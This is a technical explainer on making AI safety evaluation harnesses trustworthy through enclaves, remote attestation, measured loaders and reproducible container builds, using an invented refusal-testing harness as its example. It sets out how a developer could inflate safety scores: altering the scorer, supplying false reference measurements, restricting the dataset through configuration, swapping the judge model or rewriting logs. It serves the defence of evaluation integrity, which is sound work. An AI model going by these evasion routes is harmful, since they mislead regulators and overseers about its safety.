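# Reproducible Builds and Signed Provenance for AI Evaluation Harnesses

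## Why an attestation hash needs source code behind it

AI developers and outside evaluators use software to test models for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and they publish the scores. Whoever controls the computer can change that software or report results from a program that never ran. Confidential computing, a family of hardware features for running programs on machines whose owners one does not trust, partly addresses this because the processor can sign a record of the software it started. The record is a hash, a short string that identifies the software without describing it. Anyone who receives the hash still has to find out which program it belongs to and whether someone competent has read that program. Reproducible builds help by letting outsiders rebuild the program from its source code and check that they get the same hash. Signed provenance helps by recording who built the program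 and from which source.

### Hashes, harnesses and images

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any size and returns a string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated string. Nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string or make a second file with the same string. A hash can therefore identify a file, but it doesn't describe what the file contains. When the hash changes, a reader can't tell from the new one whether someone corrected a typo or inserted a backdoor.

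An evaluation harness is the software that feeds test tasks to an AI model, collects its answers and scores them. In its engineering guidance, Anthropic uses the term for the infrastructure that runs evaluations from end to end. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes Inspect, a framework in which each evaluation combines a dataset of tasks, a solver that answers them, and a scorer that judges the answers.

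This section uses an invented harness, refusal-eval, as an example. Its dataset holds 1,000 harmful requests, its solver passes each one to the model, and its scorer records whether the model refused. The model's developer also wrote the harness and keeps its source code in a repository, where every saved state (a "commit") has its own identifier. An auditor has reviewed one of these commits, called C here.

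The harness also needs libraries, settings and a language runtime to run. Developers pack these and the harness into a container image, which is a filesystem made of layers. The image digest is a hash that identifies one exact image. The digest of the refusal-eval image built from commit C is D.

### Enclaves and remote attestation

An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Intel SGX isolates a single process, while Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains where the protection comes from. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature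 came from a genuine chip. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a separate key, which it creates afresh each time an enclave starts. An evaluator can therefore bring secret test questions and a developer secret model weights without either seeing the other's material. Trask and colleagues piloted this with a Google model.

When the enclave starts, the hardware records one or more hashes of the software inside. This is the launch measurement, M in the example. M depends on D and on the operating system and firmware underneath. A hardware attestation is a report that contains M and is signed with a key rooted in the chip.

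Remote attestation is the procedure by which someone elsewhere obtains and checks such a report. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, names the roles involved. The attester, here the enclave running refusal-eval, produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises the evidence, and the relying party acts on the outcome, as a regulator might when deciding whether to believe a published refusal rate. The verifier needs an endorsement from the chip manufacturer and a reference value, meaning the measurement it should expect to see, from a reference value provider. One party may hold several roles, so the developer of refusal-eval can easily end up as the reference value provider too.

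The exchange itself is short:

1. The verifier sends the enclave an unpredictable number, called a nonce.
2. The enclave obtains a signed report that contains both M and the nonce.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, and checks the nonce so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The verifier compares M with the reference value.

Trail of Bits' *Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves* describes how the messaging app Signal checks its server's enclave. Signal's developers write the expected measurement into the app's build settings, and the app compares it with the measurement the enclave presents.

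### A changed scorer behind a valid signature

Suppose a model gives 700 plain refusals on refusal-eval, 100 answers that comply, and 200 that are evasive, such as discussing the history of toxicology when asked how to make a poison. The scorer at commit C counts only plain refusals, so the refusal rate is 70%. Before the official run, the developer edits the scorer to count evasive answers as refusals too, which raises the rate to 90%.

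The edited harness has a new image digest, D′, and a new launch measurement, M′. Every hardware check still succeeds because the chip is genuine, the certificates are valid, the nonce is fresh, and the chip has correctly signed the measurement of the software it started. The only sign of the edit is that the report contains M′ instead of M.

A verifier who knows that M is the hash of the reviewed code will reject a report containing M′. A verifier who asked the developer for the reference value may have been given M′, and would then accept the report. An outsider who sees both hashes but can't connect either one to source code learns only that the two programs differ, and the difference could be as minor as a corrected spelling mistake.

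Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes this as a general gap. When the software is secret, the verifier can confirm that something with a given measurement is running, but must trust the reference value provider for everything else. Imamura credits this observation to Sadeghi and Stüble, who pointed out in 2004 that a program's hash identifies it but doesn't guarantee anything about what it does.

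### Who supplies the reference value

In the subtitle of *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, a talk at the FOSDEM developer conference in February 2024, Poll and Meyer call remote attestation "worthless" without reproducible builds, which give a bit-for-bit identical result whenever someone uses the same source, tools and settings. Reference values often come from a third party, and nobody can audit their origin. According to the slides, any software vendor the verifier trusts can therefore mount an attack by delivering the reference value of a malicious program. The verifier can check that the value is authentic but cannot inspect the code.

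A company that compiles the whole system from source removes the other vendors, but its customers still have to trust the company itself. Poll and Meyer therefore want the reference value to follow from the source code alone, so that end users can compute it themselves. In RFC 9334's terms, the verifier is then its own reference value provider. Imamura (2026) notes in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* that this arrangement adds no further trusted party.

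Trask and colleagues point out that users can leave the rebuilding to an auditor or a peer, since all honest rebuilders get the same values and just one of them publishing a mismatch exposes a substitution. Outsiders then need to assume only that one rebuilder is honest, which is a much weaker assumption than that the developer is honest. But someone still has to do the rebuilding, and Trail of Bits found that in practice hardly anyone does.

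Enclave measurements often cannot be reproduced. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 enclave deployments and reproduced the measurements of ten, seven from public documentation and three with help from the developers. They could not attempt another 88 because those deployments lacked published source code, a published reference to compare with, or both.

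Even an unexplained measurement has some value, because M changes if the developer swaps the scorer between two launches or the cloud operator starts a different image. A hospital that trusts its software supplier and worries only about the cloud company may need nothing more. A safety evaluation is a harder case, because the developer whose model is under test gains most from a lenient scorer and may also supply the reference value. Imamura's threat model fits this case well because it assumes the developer may cheat by presenting forged or outdated reference values.

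In *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues raise a more practical objection, that users who trust no one would have to read all the source code and rebuild everything, which is impossible. Reviewers miss critical flaws for years, and cloud services commonly change every week, sometimes urgently to fix a security hole. They propose that everyone who vouches for a piece of code should sign a statement saying so and enter it in a transparency log, a public append-only record. An auditor who later suspects foul play can trace the code to whoever signed for it. This deters cheating but does not prevent it. It complements reproducible builds more than it replaces them, because the log's rules can require a build that auditors can check. The objection probably has less force for an evaluation harness than for a cloud service, because evaluators can freeze a harness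 for a whole round of tests.

*Transparency has value*, a blog post on cloud confidential computing, questions whether builds can stay reproducible, since compiler and library updates tend to reintroduce small differences in the output. It instead suggests using build services whose statements outsiders can believe without fully trusting the operator. That helps only if outsiders can also inspect the build service's software. Otherwise, as Imamura warns, trust would "simply shift" to whoever supplies the reference measurements for that software.

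### The chain from enclave to review

To connect a running copy of refusal-eval with the code the auditor read, an outsider has to trace the enclave to its measurement, then to the image, the build, the source commit and finally the review, and somebody could cheat at any of these steps.

| Link | What the outsider has to establish | Who could cheat, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave to measurement | A genuine chip measured this software and signed M | The cloud operator replays an old report |
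| Measurement to image | M stands for image D on top of known system software | The cloud operator supplies altered firmware; the developer passes off M′ as the measurement for D |
| Image to build | D is the output of the recorded build | The build service swaps the output |
| Build to commit | The build used commit C and no other code | The developer slips in a file that is not in the repository |
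| Commit to review | A competent auditor read C and approved it | The auditor signs without reading; the developer shows the auditor different code |

The link between build and commit has already failed in practice. *Attestable builds* (Hugenroth, Lins et al., 2025) recounts the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a software package whose compromise exposed servers running the remote-login program OpenSSH. In many open-source projects, the maintainer prepares some build files by hand and passes them, in an archive with the source, to the person who builds the final package. The XZ attacker hid a malicious file in that archive. The file was not in the repository, so a reviewer who read only the repository could not have found it.

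Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues note that a cloud operator can slow a service down or hold back an update, but can affect what happens inside the enclave only through code it contributes. According to *Transparency has value*, all the public cloud providers do contribute code, inserting their own firmware into confidential virtual machines, and a customer's machine may restart at any time on a new, unannounced version. The chip manufacturer's closed code runs beneath that firmware, and outsiders cannot rebuild it. Trask and colleagues accept this because the same manufacturer signs the attestation report anyway, and because the code is identical for every user, so an operator cannot use it to target a particular one.

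A correct measurement at launch also proves little if someone can alter the software afterwards. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that accepts remote logins, where an administrator could change the code after the signed hash has gone out. The reviewer has to check the source for ways to make such changes. Reviews are themselves open to what Imamura calls selective disclosure, because a developer can commission many audits and show only the favourable ones.

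### The same software, the same score and a good test

Even specialists use the word "reproducible" to mean different things. Wilde and colleagues asked 12 maintainers of enclave projects what it meant to them, and some gave more than one answer. Seven described published results or program output that others could replicate, and five described software that works as expected. Only three described getting the same binary from the same source, which is the sense that matters for a launch measurement.

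Even with a reproducible build of refusal-eval, scores can differ because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, which is why Anthropic advises running each task several times. Two runs of image D, with the same measurement M, might give refusal rates of 70.4% and 69.1% without any tampering. Matching scores also don't prove that the software was the same. If the model under test never gives evasive answers, the reviewed scorer and the altered one produce the same rate.

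An attestation doesn't show whether the test is any good. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* reports a case from an Anthropic engineer named Buleandra, in which a newer model appeared to do better at writing database queries. The model tended to cap the number of rows each query returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once Buleandra fixed the harness, much of the improvement disappeared. A reproducible build and a valid hardware attestation would have correctly shown that the defective harness had run, but someone still had to examine how the harness worked to find the defect.

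## Which parts of an evaluation harness the hash covers

A launch measurement covers only what is in the enclave when it starts. Evaluation harnesses take in more material afterward, such as test questions from a dataset site, model weights from a disk, and verdicts from another company's model. If the developer changes any of this later material, the harness can produce a different score under the same M. To rely on M, an outsider therefore has to know what the harness consists of and when each part enters the enclave.

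### The parts of a harness

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, is a convenient example because its code is open. The first example in its documentation is a test of short factual questions, with a task file of fewer than twenty lines. The file names a dataset on the hosting site Hugging Face, sends each question to the model, and passes the answers to a grading model. It contains neither the grader nor the questions, which Inspect downloads when the run starts. In another example, the model under test grades its own answers unless whoever starts the run names a different grader on the command line.

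The model may run on the same machine, where an inference server (a program such as vLLM) loads the weights and generates the answers, or it may be accessed through a provider's API. Agent tasks, where the model acts as well as answers, also need a sandbox, usually a separate container in which the model's shell commands run. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* page, the tool and scorer code stays in the main process, and only the commands it sends run in the sandbox.

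The invented harness refusal-eval has the same parts on a small scale. Its repository at commit C holds the task file, a system prompt, the scorer, and the instructions that the scorer sends to a judge model. The judge sorts each answer into plain refusal, evasion or compliance, and the scorer counts the plain refusals. A few of the 1,000 requests ask the model to do something harmful in a Linux shell, so the harness also needs a sandbox. Suppose the developer packages all this in the most convenient way and runs it in an enclave:

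| Part | Where the harness gets it | Does M change when it changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Task file and prompts | In the image | Yes |
| Scorer and the judge's instructions | In the image | Yes |
| Inspect, other libraries, inference server | In the image | Yes, unless a script installs them at startup |
| Test requests | Downloaded from Hugging Face after launch | No |
| Weights of the model under test | Read from a disk after launch | No |
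| Judge model | Called over the network | No |
| Sandbox image for agent tasks | Pulled by name after launch | No |
| Configuration | Start command, environment variables, settings files | Depends on the platform |

An auditor who has read C and recognises M knows how this version of refusal-eval runs the test, but not which questions it uses, which model answers them or which model grades the answers.

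### How an image becomes a measurement

The route from D to M differs between cloud platforms. On AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, everything in the container image ends up in the measurement. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) describes the conversion. A tool called nitro-cli extracts the files from the container image and packs them into an enclave image file, together with a Linux kernel, the kernel's boot command line and a small archive of startup programs. A further archive holds the container's files, its start command and its environment variables. At launch the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, computes three hashes called platform configuration registers (PCRs):

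```
PCR0 = H( Z | H( kernel | command line | all archives ) )
PCR1 = H( Z | H( kernel | command line | startup archive ) )
PCR2 = H( Z | H( container archive ) )
```

H is the hash function SHA-384, Z is a string of 48 zero bytes, and the bar means concatenation. For refusal-eval, M is the three values PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2. Editing the scorer changes only PCR0 and PCR2, and a new kernel changes only PCR0 and PCR1, so an outsider can see whether a change happened in the harness or in the system beneath it. None of the registers contains D, because the hypervisor hashes the extracted files. To connect D with M, somebody has to convert the image again and compare the result with the values that nitro-cli prints at the end of a build.

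Trail of Bits found that the formulas don't mark where one section ends and the next begins, so someone can move bytes from the start of the container archive to the end of the startup archive without changing PCR0. It knew of no way to exploit this but recommends checking PCR1 and PCR2 as well. AWS also supplies the kernel and startup programs already compiled, and when Trail of Bits built them from AWS's published source, none of the hashes matched. The kernel's settings probably explain its mismatch, but the startup program and a driver also differed between AWS's repository and the copy on a rented server. So a PCR1 that matches the expected value shows that AWS's usual binaries ran, but not which source they were built from.

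AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* adds that an enclave in debug mode reports all-zero registers, which a verifier has to reject. It also describes PCR8, a hash of the certificate that signed the enclave image, and recommends using it with another register for access rules that should survive software updates. That flexibility is a drawback for an evaluation because, if the developer of refusal-eval holds the signing key, a verifier who checks only PCR8 will accept both the reviewed scorer and the altered one.

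Google Confidential Space adds another layer in between, a Google-supplied guest operating system that fetches and starts the customer's container. A Google service signs a token describing both the guest and the container. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* lists the token's fields, which include the container's image digest, its full start command, its environment variables, and any of these settings that the operator overrode at launch. Reading D from the token is easier than converting an image again, but the verifier has to trust the guest to report D correctly and Google to sign only what the guest reported. The guest's version and the container fields together serve the same purpose as M. The guest's version changes even when D doesn't, because each guest image counts as the latest for only about a month.

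Verifiers use a policy to state what they will accept, and Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* gives the expression for testing each field. It is easy to leave one out. In a Google tutorial, one bank audits another bank's program for counting customers in a given city. The policy checks the guest, the operator's account and the auditor's signature on the image, but not the start command, which names the city. The tutorial counts customers in Seattle, but the same approved image could count them in any other city, as the banks intend. In an evaluation, however, the start command may determine which questions the model gets. NCC Group (2025), a security firm that reviewed Confidential Space, also warned that a policy may accept a debug version of the guest if it doesn't check that the guest is a supported production release.

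Intel TDX has one register for the virtual machine's initial memory and four more that software can add to as the machine boots. The open-source system dstack uses these registers when it runs ordinary containers. It starts a standard guest and, before launching any containers, hashes the configuration file that lists them and adds the hash to the last register. This fixes D indirectly if the file names refusal-eval by its digest, but if the file uses a label such as "latest", the register covers only the label.

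Some platforms leave the container out of the measurement. Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation* describes one such design, used by the open-source project Confidential Containers. The hardware measures the guest but not the container images, because hashing several gigabytes of images would slow every start and tie each guest to one workload. Instead, the guest accepts images signed or encrypted by someone the workload's owner trusts. The reviewed scorer and the altered one therefore run under the same M as long as the same party signs both. This suits a company protecting its own software from a cloud provider, which is the case Red Hat considers. For refusal-eval, either the auditor would have to hold the signing key or the guest would have to report D as well.

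### The measured loader

Putting everything in the image would settle most of these questions, but the weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran safety benchmarks in Nitro enclaves, which have no permanent storage and keep files in memory. An enclave can need several times as much memory as the size of its image, so they had to send in the weights and datasets after launch. Keeping the weights out of the image also lets an evaluator who tests ten models with one harness approve one M instead of ten.

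A measured loader solves this. It is a small program that is part of the image, so M covers its code, and it hashes whatever arrives later. In refusal-eval it would work like this:

1. The enclave starts with the loader and the harness code, and the hardware records M.
2. The loader copies the model weights and the 1,000 requests into the enclave's memory.
3. It computes a separate hash of each before any other program uses them.
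4. The harness runs the test, and the loader hashes the results.
5. The loader asks the hardware for a signed report containing M, the verifier's nonce and the three hashes.

Attestation reports have a field for data that the running program supplies. The hardware attests to M but copies the three hashes into this field without checking them. An outsider can trust them only because M identifies the loader and a reviewer has read its code. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, the signed report links the hashes of the model, the audit code and the dataset to the final score. A Confidential Space token could hold the same hashes, because a program can request up to six values in it, each long enough for a SHA-256 hash.

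Reviewers can check a loader for a few specific mistakes. If the loader hashes a file on the host's disk and the harness later reads that file again, the host can replace it between the two reads. If the loader joins its inputs before hashing, an attacker may be able to move bytes from one input to another without changing the hash, as with PCR0. Code loaded later may also try to overwrite hashes the loader has already recorded, which is why Schnabl and colleagues run the model and the audit code in a sandbox.

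Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells access to models running in enclaves, deals with the swapped file differently, by leaving the weights on disk and checking every piece as it is read. Its tool divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each block to 32 bytes. It packs 128 of those hashes into a new block, hashes that block, and repeats until a single root hash is left. A 140 GB model has about 34 million blocks and needs four levels of hashes. The extra storage is 1/128 + 1/128² + …, or about 0.8%, which matches Tinfoil's measurement. The root hash goes into the kernel's command line, which the hardware measures at launch. A standard Linux component, dm-verity, then compares each block with the tree of hashes and returns an error if the block doesn't match. In Tinfoil's tests, this made loading weights from a fast disk take about 80% longer, but it doesn't slow the model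 once the weights are in GPU memory.

With Tinfoil's method, changing the weights changes M. With a loader like that of Schnabl and colleagues, M is the same for every model and the hash of the weights appears next to it. The loader suits an evaluator with many models to test, but verifiers then have to compare several values, and one who checks only M can't tell which weights were loaded. This matters most if the loader also accepts the scoring code, because an altered scorer would run under the approved M and a verifier could detect it only from the hash of the scoring code. For that reason, refusal-eval keeps its scorer in the image and uses the loader only for weights and test requests.

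### Inputs that escape the measurement

A loader covers only the inputs that pass through it, and the convenient version of refusal-eval has several that don't. Image names often cause trouble because developers usually refer to a container image by a tag such as refusal-eval:latest, which its publisher can point at a different image at any time. Unless told to build the image itself, nitro-cli uses any local image with that name and checks the registry only if it finds none. An old or altered image can therefore end up in the enclave under the right name. M will be correct for that image, but people may mistake it for the measurement of the reviewed one. The remedy is to use the digest D in place of every tag. On Confidential Space, the policy should test the reported digest, not the image's name.

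Software fetched at startup is harder to notice. A script that installs a library when the enclave starts gets whatever version the package site offers that day. Some installations of Inspect also lack the small helper programs it places inside sandboxes, and download them on first use. The UK AI Security Institute provides a command that the developer can run during the build to fetch these programs. The developer can also install every other package at a fixed version during the build, so that nothing is left to download at startup. Cutting off the enclave's network access also helps, because a forgotten download then fails visibly.

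Test data can include code. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Datasets* page, some Hugging Face datasets run Python code to assemble their files, though Inspect allows this only if the task's author enables it. Individual test items can also fetch files from a web address or include a setup script for the sandbox. The function that loads a Hugging Face dataset has a revision setting, but the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.dataset* reference shows that this is empty by default, so the data can change unless the author specifies a revision. Pinning a revision is enough if the hosting site serves the correct files. Hashing the data on arrival also detects incorrect ones.

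Changing the configuration is probably the easiest way for a developer to get a better score, because it requires no change to the code. Every command-line option in Inspect has a matching environment variable, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Options* page, and INSPECT_EVAL_LIMIT restricts a run to part of the dataset. Suppose the model refuses 700 of refusal-eval's 1,000 requests, including 95 of the first 100. Setting the limit to 100 raises the reported refusal rate from 70% to 95% without changing image D.

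Other options cause similar problems. One replaces the system prompt, so a developer could add an instruction to refuse anything doubtful. Another sets fallback models to try when a provider's safety filter refuses a request, which would particularly distort a refusal test. A third controls how the harness combines repeated attempts at the same question. If the harness sends each request five times and keeps the highest score, a request that the model refuses half the time has a 97% chance of counting as refused.

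On Nitro, the start command and environment variables are in the image, so changing them changes PCR2. On Confidential Space, they appear in the token, and the policy has to require that the operator overrode nothing. Neither platform detects a settings file added after launch. Inspect automatically reads a .env file from its working directory or, if there is none, from a parent directory. The startup script of refusal-eval should therefore set every option, clear any other Inspect variables and exit if it finds such a file. Inspect's control command can also change some limits during a run, so the signed results should include the final settings and the number of requests the model received.

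When the judge model sits behind an outside API, M covers the judge's instructions and the model name the harness sends, but the provider can change the model behind that name. If a new version counts 50 of the 200 evasive answers as plain refusals, the refusal rate rises from 70% to 75% and M stays the same. The provider may make such a change without knowing that the harness exists, but it has a motive to do so deliberately if its own model is under test.

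An evaluator can avoid relying on the judge's provider by running an open-weight judge inside the enclave and having the loader hash its weights. If that takes too much memory, the judge can run in a second enclave, whose attestation the harness checks before sending any answers. An evaluator who has to use a commercial API can publish the answers for others to grade again, which can expose a biased judge but can't show which model gave the original verdicts. The model under test also needs to have its weights hashed and run in an enclave, because a provider who hosts it elsewhere could answer the harness with a more cautious model than the one it sells.

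Agent sandboxes have the same tag problem. By default, Inspect starts a standard Python image by its tag, and the UK AI Security Institute advises authors who want to control updates to add the digest. An offline option makes Inspect use images already on the machine and stop if one is missing, but according to the documentation it checks only the image's name, so the digest is still necessary. UK AI Security Institute staff say Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, and the sandbox can be on a rented cloud service. Whoever controls that service can return false output, such as reporting that a file the model deleted is still there, and the scorer will grade it. The sandbox therefore has to run in the same enclave as the harness or in another enclave that the harness has checked.

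Inspect's own log helps an investigator find many of these changes. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.log* reference, the log records, among other things, the source commit, whether the working copy had uncommitted changes, the package versions, the judge model's name, and any settings changed during the run. It gives the dataset's name, location and size, but not a hash of its contents. The reference also documents functions for editing scores and rewriting a log after the run, which have legitimate uses such as correcting a grading error. If a log leaves the enclave unsigned, readers therefore have to trust that the developer hasn't altered it. refusal-eval's loader hashes the complete log before releasing it and puts that hash in the signed report.

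## Building container images that anyone can rebuild

An auditor who has approved commit C of refusal-eval still has to show that image D came from it. The most direct way is for other people to build the image from C and see whether they also get D. Developers describe an image in a Dockerfile, a text file of instructions that Docker carries out in order. Two builds from an ordinary Dockerfile usually give different digests even if the code hasn't changed, so this check usually fails at first. Most of the causes are harmless and a developer can remove them, but Docker doesn't do so by default.

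### What counts as the same image

*Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) distinguishes bit-for-bit reproducibility from two looser standards. A rebuilt image is functionally equivalent to the original if it contains the same software components at the same versions. A Dockerfile is rebuildable if the build still finishes, regardless of what it produces. A functionally equivalent copy of refusal-eval would very likely run the test in the same way. But changing even one byte changes D, so a verifier who compares hashes can use only the bit-for-bit standard.

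In *Remote attestations are useless without reproducible builds*, Brousseau breaks that standard into three tests. A build should produce the same result when run twice in a row, when run under another user or operating system, and when run on another computer. Brousseau, an engineer at Turnkey, which runs its software in Nitro enclaves, concedes that the third test may require the second computer to imitate the first by setting its clock or emulating its processor.

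AWS's *Establishing verifiable security* distinguishes deterministic builds, which give the same output from the same inputs, from reproducible builds, which also let outsiders obtain those inputs. If the only copy of a library is on the developer's own server, the build may be deterministic, but an auditor may not be able to repeat it.

### Why two builds differ

Images built from identical inputs can still differ because the build adds details of its own, most often timestamps. Docker writes the creation time into the image's configuration, and every file in a layer has a modification time. Debian's package tools log the time of each installation, and the logs stay in the image. Python saves compiled modules in .pyc files, which by default contain the source file's modification time. Package managers also leave caches that contain dates.

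The build machine can also introduce differences. A tool that packs files in the order the disk lists them can produce different archives from the same files. Compilers may write the name of the build folder into debugging information, and Brousseau lists the username, time zone, number of processor cores and kernel version among other details that can affect a binary. Reproducible Builds, a project that members of the Debian Linux community launched in 2015, tracks such cases. In its February report, Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a clock application whose sound files differed between builds because the audio converter gave each one a new serial number.

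Signatures made during the build are harder to reproduce. Many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, so signing the same file twice gives two different signatures, and a rebuilder doesn't have the developer's private key. Fixing the random number is dangerous because, with the common scheme ECDSA, anyone who sees two different messages signed with the same private key and random number can calculate that key. In its May report, Reproducible Builds (2026) relays a similar warning from the security specialist David A. Wheeler about naive ways of making signatures repeatable. It is safer to leave signatures out of the image and publish them in separate files.

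Other differences appear because the inputs change between builds. A Dockerfile that installs a package without naming a version gets the newest one, which may change overnight. These changes can go unnoticed for months. The May report also describes a developer who could not reproduce grep, a standard text-search tool, although the Arch Linux distribution's rebuild server listed it as reproducible. The build downloads translations from a remote site, and these had since changed.

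### A reproducible Dockerfile for refusal-eval

A developer in a hurry might write this Dockerfile for the invented harness:

```
FROM python:3.12-slim
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y gcc
RUN pip install inspect-ai vllm
COPY . /app
CMD ["python", "/app/run.py"]
```

It starts from a small Debian image with Python, adds a C compiler that the inference server needs, installs Inspect and the server, and copies in the harness. Each of the first four lines can give a different result tomorrow. A reproducible version is longer (angle brackets mark values that the developer fills in):

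```
# syntax=docker/dockerfile@sha256:<frontend digest>
FROM python:3.12-slim@sha256:<base digest>
ARG SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH
ENV PYTHONDONTWRITEBYTECODE=1
COPY repro-sources-list.sh requirements.txt /tmp/
RUN bash /tmp/repro-sources-list.sh && \
    apt-get update && \
    apt-get install -y --no-install-recommends gcc libc6-dev && \
    rm -rf /var/lib/apt/lists/* /var/cache/* /var/log/*
RUN pip install --no-cache-dir --no-compile --only-binary :all: \
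    --require-hashes -r /tmp/requirements.txt
COPY harness/ /app/
CMD ["python", "/app/run.py"]
```

**Base image.** Adding the digest to the tag makes Docker accept only the exact image the developer tested. The Dockerfile's first line also uses a digest to pin the program that interprets the file. *StageX* (Grove and Vick, 2026) includes this practice too.

**System packages.** Debian keeps dated snapshots of its whole archive, but its installer, apt, doesn't use them unless configured to. Reproducible Builds' *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH* page links to a script that configures apt this way, and refusal-eval keeps a copy in its repository for the auditor to read. The snapshot's date fixes the version of every package, including gcc's dependencies, and apt checks each download against the hashes in Debian's signed index. The last line of the install step deletes the package lists, caches and logs.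 This must happen in the same RUN instruction as the installation, because each instruction creates a layer and deleting a file in a later layer leaves the earlier copy in the image.

AWS's worked example, which compiles a cryptographic library, takes a weaker approach. It pins the version numbers of five packages but installs them from Ubuntu's live archive, so the build will fail once Ubuntu replaces one of those versions. Packages that the five depend on can also change. The example limits the effect of these changes by compiling in one image and copying only the finished library into a second, clean one.

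The file requirements.txt lists every Python package with an exact version and a SHA-256 hash. With --require-hashes, pip stops if any package lacks a hash, including indirect dependencies, which developers easily forget. Building a package from source can download tools that the hashes don't cover, so the --only-binary option makes pip use prebuilt packages.

Two settings prevent `.pyc` bytecode files because the files come from two sources. The `--no-compile` option stops pip from creating them for the packages it installs, and `PYTHONDONTWRITEBYTECODE` stops Python from creating them for the modules it loads while pip runs.

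**The harness itself.** "COPY ." takes everything in the developer's folder, including uncommitted edits and any forgotten .env file. The new version copies one named folder, and the build command takes that folder straight from the repository at commit C:

```
export SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH=<commit time of C, in seconds>
docker buildx create --use \
  --driver-opt image=moby/buildkit@sha256:<builder digest>
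docker buildx build --no-cache --platform linux/amd64 --provenance=false \
  --output type=oci,dest=refusal-eval.tar,rewrite-timestamp=true \
  "<repository>#<C>"
```

SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH is a time, in seconds since the start of 1970, that many build tools use in place of the current time. According to the documentation of BuildKit, the program that builds images for Docker, this value sets the dates in the image's configuration and history but not the dates of the files inside. The developer has to add rewrite-timestamp=true, available since BuildKit 0.13, to apply it to the files too. This option is off by default because rewriting the layers takes extra time. Red Hat's *Working with reproducible container builds* gives the matching options for Buildah, an alternative builder.

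The other options also affect the digest. It may change from one BuildKit release to another, according to a note in BuildKit's test code. It also depends on the platform, and AWS's example gives one image ID for Intel and AMD processors and another for ARM. Without --no-cache, a second build on the same machine may reuse the first build's layers, in which case the digests will match even though nothing has been rebuilt. The --provenance=false option stops Docker from attaching a record of the build that includes its start and finish times. That record is useful, but it should be kept outside the image.

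An evaluator can pin someone else's harness without editing its Dockerfile by giving BuildKit a policy file that replaces tags with digests and attaches an expected hash to each download. Pins in either file also keep old security holes in the image. Malka and colleagues reviewed the literature and found contradictory advice for this reason. Some authors recommend exact digests, and others recommend tags that receive updates. Exact digests suit a harness that runs for a few weeks in an enclave without network access. Anyone who reuses the harness next year should update the pins and have the new commit reviewed.

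### Finding what still differs

Even a careful Dockerfile often fails its first rebuild test. The developer then needs to know which of perhaps 50,000 files differ. diffoci compares two container images and prints the name of each differing file with its two hashes. Suda (2023) introduced the tool in *diffoci* by comparing Docker's official Go image with a local rebuild. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) tried this comparison with a later Go image and found that three of the five layers matched. One of the other two was 291,165 bytes locally and 291,156 in the official image, a mismatch Solarin attributes to timestamps and other metadata.

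A second tool, diffoscope, unpacks the differing files and any archives inside them, and shows the contents side by side. Suppose diffoci reports that /app/version.json differs between two builds of refusal-eval. Diffoscope shows that one copy contains the hostname "laptop-7" and the other "ci-runner-2". The developer deletes the line of code that writes the hostname, and the auditor reviews the new commit. AWS also suggests reprotest, which repeats a build under deliberately varied conditions and so finds causes of differences that two runs on one laptop would miss.

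An auditor could in principle accept a mismatch after confirming that every difference is harmless, but someone would have to repeat that inspection for each new image. A verifier who knows only the hash of the rebuilt image would still see the wrong M. The differences may also go beyond dates. Solarin looked for images that differed only in metadata, not in file contents, and found none.

### Two studies of ordinary Dockerfiles

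Solarin's main experiment measured how often two back-to-back builds of the same Dockerfile match. It began with 19,262 GitHub repositories that had at least five stars and had changed a Dockerfile in 2024. Solarin drew 2,000 at random from four bands of popularity and chose one Dockerfile from each repository. Only 1,123 produced an image. Solarin built each of these twice on the same system, and the digests matched in 30 cases (2.7%). Setting SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH to the commit time and turning on timestamp rewriting made another 209 (18.6%) match. The remaining 884 (78.7%) never matched.

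Solarin then used diffoscope to look for causes. File metadata differed in every report, logs in 43%, caches in 37% and compiled files in 20%. These shares come from 954 reports, more than the 884 failures, and Solarin doesn't explain the gap. The categories overlap, so the shares can't show how many images would have matched if the developers had deleted the logs.

Malka and colleagues tested rebuilds after a longer time and on other machines. From a collection of more than 500,000 automated workflow runs on GitHub, they selected those that built an image without earlier steps that might have altered the result. Of these, 5,298 had succeeded between July and October 2023. Less than two years later, they reran them in fresh virtual machines on their own hardware, and 3,836 (72%) still produced an image. None of these images had its original digest, which is unsurprising because none of the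 workflows had set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH.

To see how much had really changed, the researchers looked for the original images. They knew where 3,620 had been, but 2,079 of those had disappeared. They could compare the package lists of 1,096 pairs:

| What matched in the original and the rebuilt image | Pairs out of 1,096 |
|---|---|
| Same packages, identical versions | 70 |
| Same packages, same major and minor versions | 271 |
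| Same packages, same major versions | 406 |
| Same packages, any versions | 573 |

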